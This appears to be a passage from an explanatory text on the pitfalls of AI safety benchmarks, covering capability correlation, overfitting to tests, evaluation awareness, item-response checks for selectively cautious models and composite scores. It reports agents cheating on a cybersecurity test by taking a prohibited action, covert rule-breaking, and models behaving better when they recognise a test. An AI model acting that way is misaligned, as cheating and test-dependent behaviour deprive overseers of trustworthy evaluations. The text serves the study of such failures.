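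With only 26 models, the 95% interval for Chatbot Arena's correlation runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be below 0.4, which Ren and colleagues count as low. A high correlation doesn't mean that the safety improvement is unreal, since users are safer if more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, whatever the cause. But the score then can't show whether a safety technique achieved more than general progress would have, so Ren and colleagues want new safety benchmarks to report their correlation with capability. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that gave random scores would also have one.

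### Optimising for the test

Any published score becomes less informative once developers select or train models to raise it. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each measured rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A fresh test of the chosen variant would remove this error.

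Training on a test's style causes a different problem, because the model does get better at that kind of question. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse prompts that resemble HarmBench's, the chatbot's score will rise, but it may still comply when a user makes the same request in an unusual way. Testing it on more HarmBench-style prompts won't reveal this weakness.

Agents can also raise a score by breaking the test's rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether one action was allowed, then took a different one that was prohibited.

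### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is misleading if a model behaves better because it recognises the test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The same year, Schoen and colleagues found evidence that recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. Training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% of test cases, but the trained model mentioned more often that it was being tested, and such awareness made rule-breaking less likely. Some of the reduction may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

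Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect such changes from the answers alone. They told models they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every HarmBench question, only in the model's weakest category, or only after a trigger phrase. A model that is cautious in only one category may refuse requests that most models accept while accepting requests elsewhere that most refuse. Such a pattern is improbable under item response theory.

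With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of normal models, this check caught 90% of runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of runs with caution throughout, because those models looked like ordinary strict ones. Comparing a model's ability on 40 questions with its earlier result caught 84% of those runs. This comparison requires an earlier result from when the model was behaving normally, because a model that had also recognised the first test would show no change.

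If few models behave this way, most flagged models will be normal, as in screening for a rare disease. The experiment also used models that followed an instruction to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to evade detection may be harder to catch.

### Composite scores

Someone choosing between two systems with conflicting scores has to decide how much each score matters. Corso and colleagues average their five scores with equal weights, although they say the weights should depend on the use. The systems in this table are invented.

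| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Shift robustness | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Calibration | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Detection | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **0.70** | **0.68** |
| **Average with adversarial robustness counted twice** | **0.60** | **0.65** |

System A wins when all measures have equal weight, and B wins when adversarial robustness has twice the weight of each other measure. They tie when it has 1.25 times the weight. A hospital that expects no attacks could reasonably choose A, while a website whose users try to evade its filter for banned images should prefer B.

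The scale of each score implicitly weights it in the average. Corso and colleagues' calibration score subtracts twice the ECE from 1. If it subtracted the ECE only once, the calibration scores would be 0.95 and 0.85, and both systems would average exactly 0.71.

Duplicate benchmarks also change the weights in an average score, because whatever they measure is counted more than once. Suppose a strict chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 50% of harmless ones, while a lenient one refuses 75% and answers 90%. With two benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, both chatbots average 80%. Adding a third benchmark of harmful requests puts the strict chatbot ahead, 84% to 79%, even though it adds no new information about either chatbot.

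Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raises the average correlation between the refusal benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. The combined score then measures strictness consistently, but a chatbot that refused everything would get the highest possible score. They recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

The main argument for composite scores is that a buyer has to choose one system. Publishing five separate scores leaves the weighting to each reader, who may do it carelessly or look only at the most familiar number. A composite makes the weights explicit, so others can criticise them. Averaging also reduces random error when several benchmarks measure the same thing, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench largely do. If one system is at least as good as another on every score and better on at least one, a composite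 with any positive weights will correctly rank it higher.

The main objection to composite scores is that a high score in one area can hide a dangerous weakness in another. System A has the higher equal-weight average even though it keeps only a tenth of its accuracy under attack. The Princeton team left safety out of its reliability average for a similar reason. Setting a minimum for each score prevents this. With a minimum of 0.3 for adversarial robustness, A would fail whatever its other scores. Evaluators who publish a composite should also publish its components and the range of weights for which the ranking holds, so that buyers can see whether A's lead depends on weights they would not choose.
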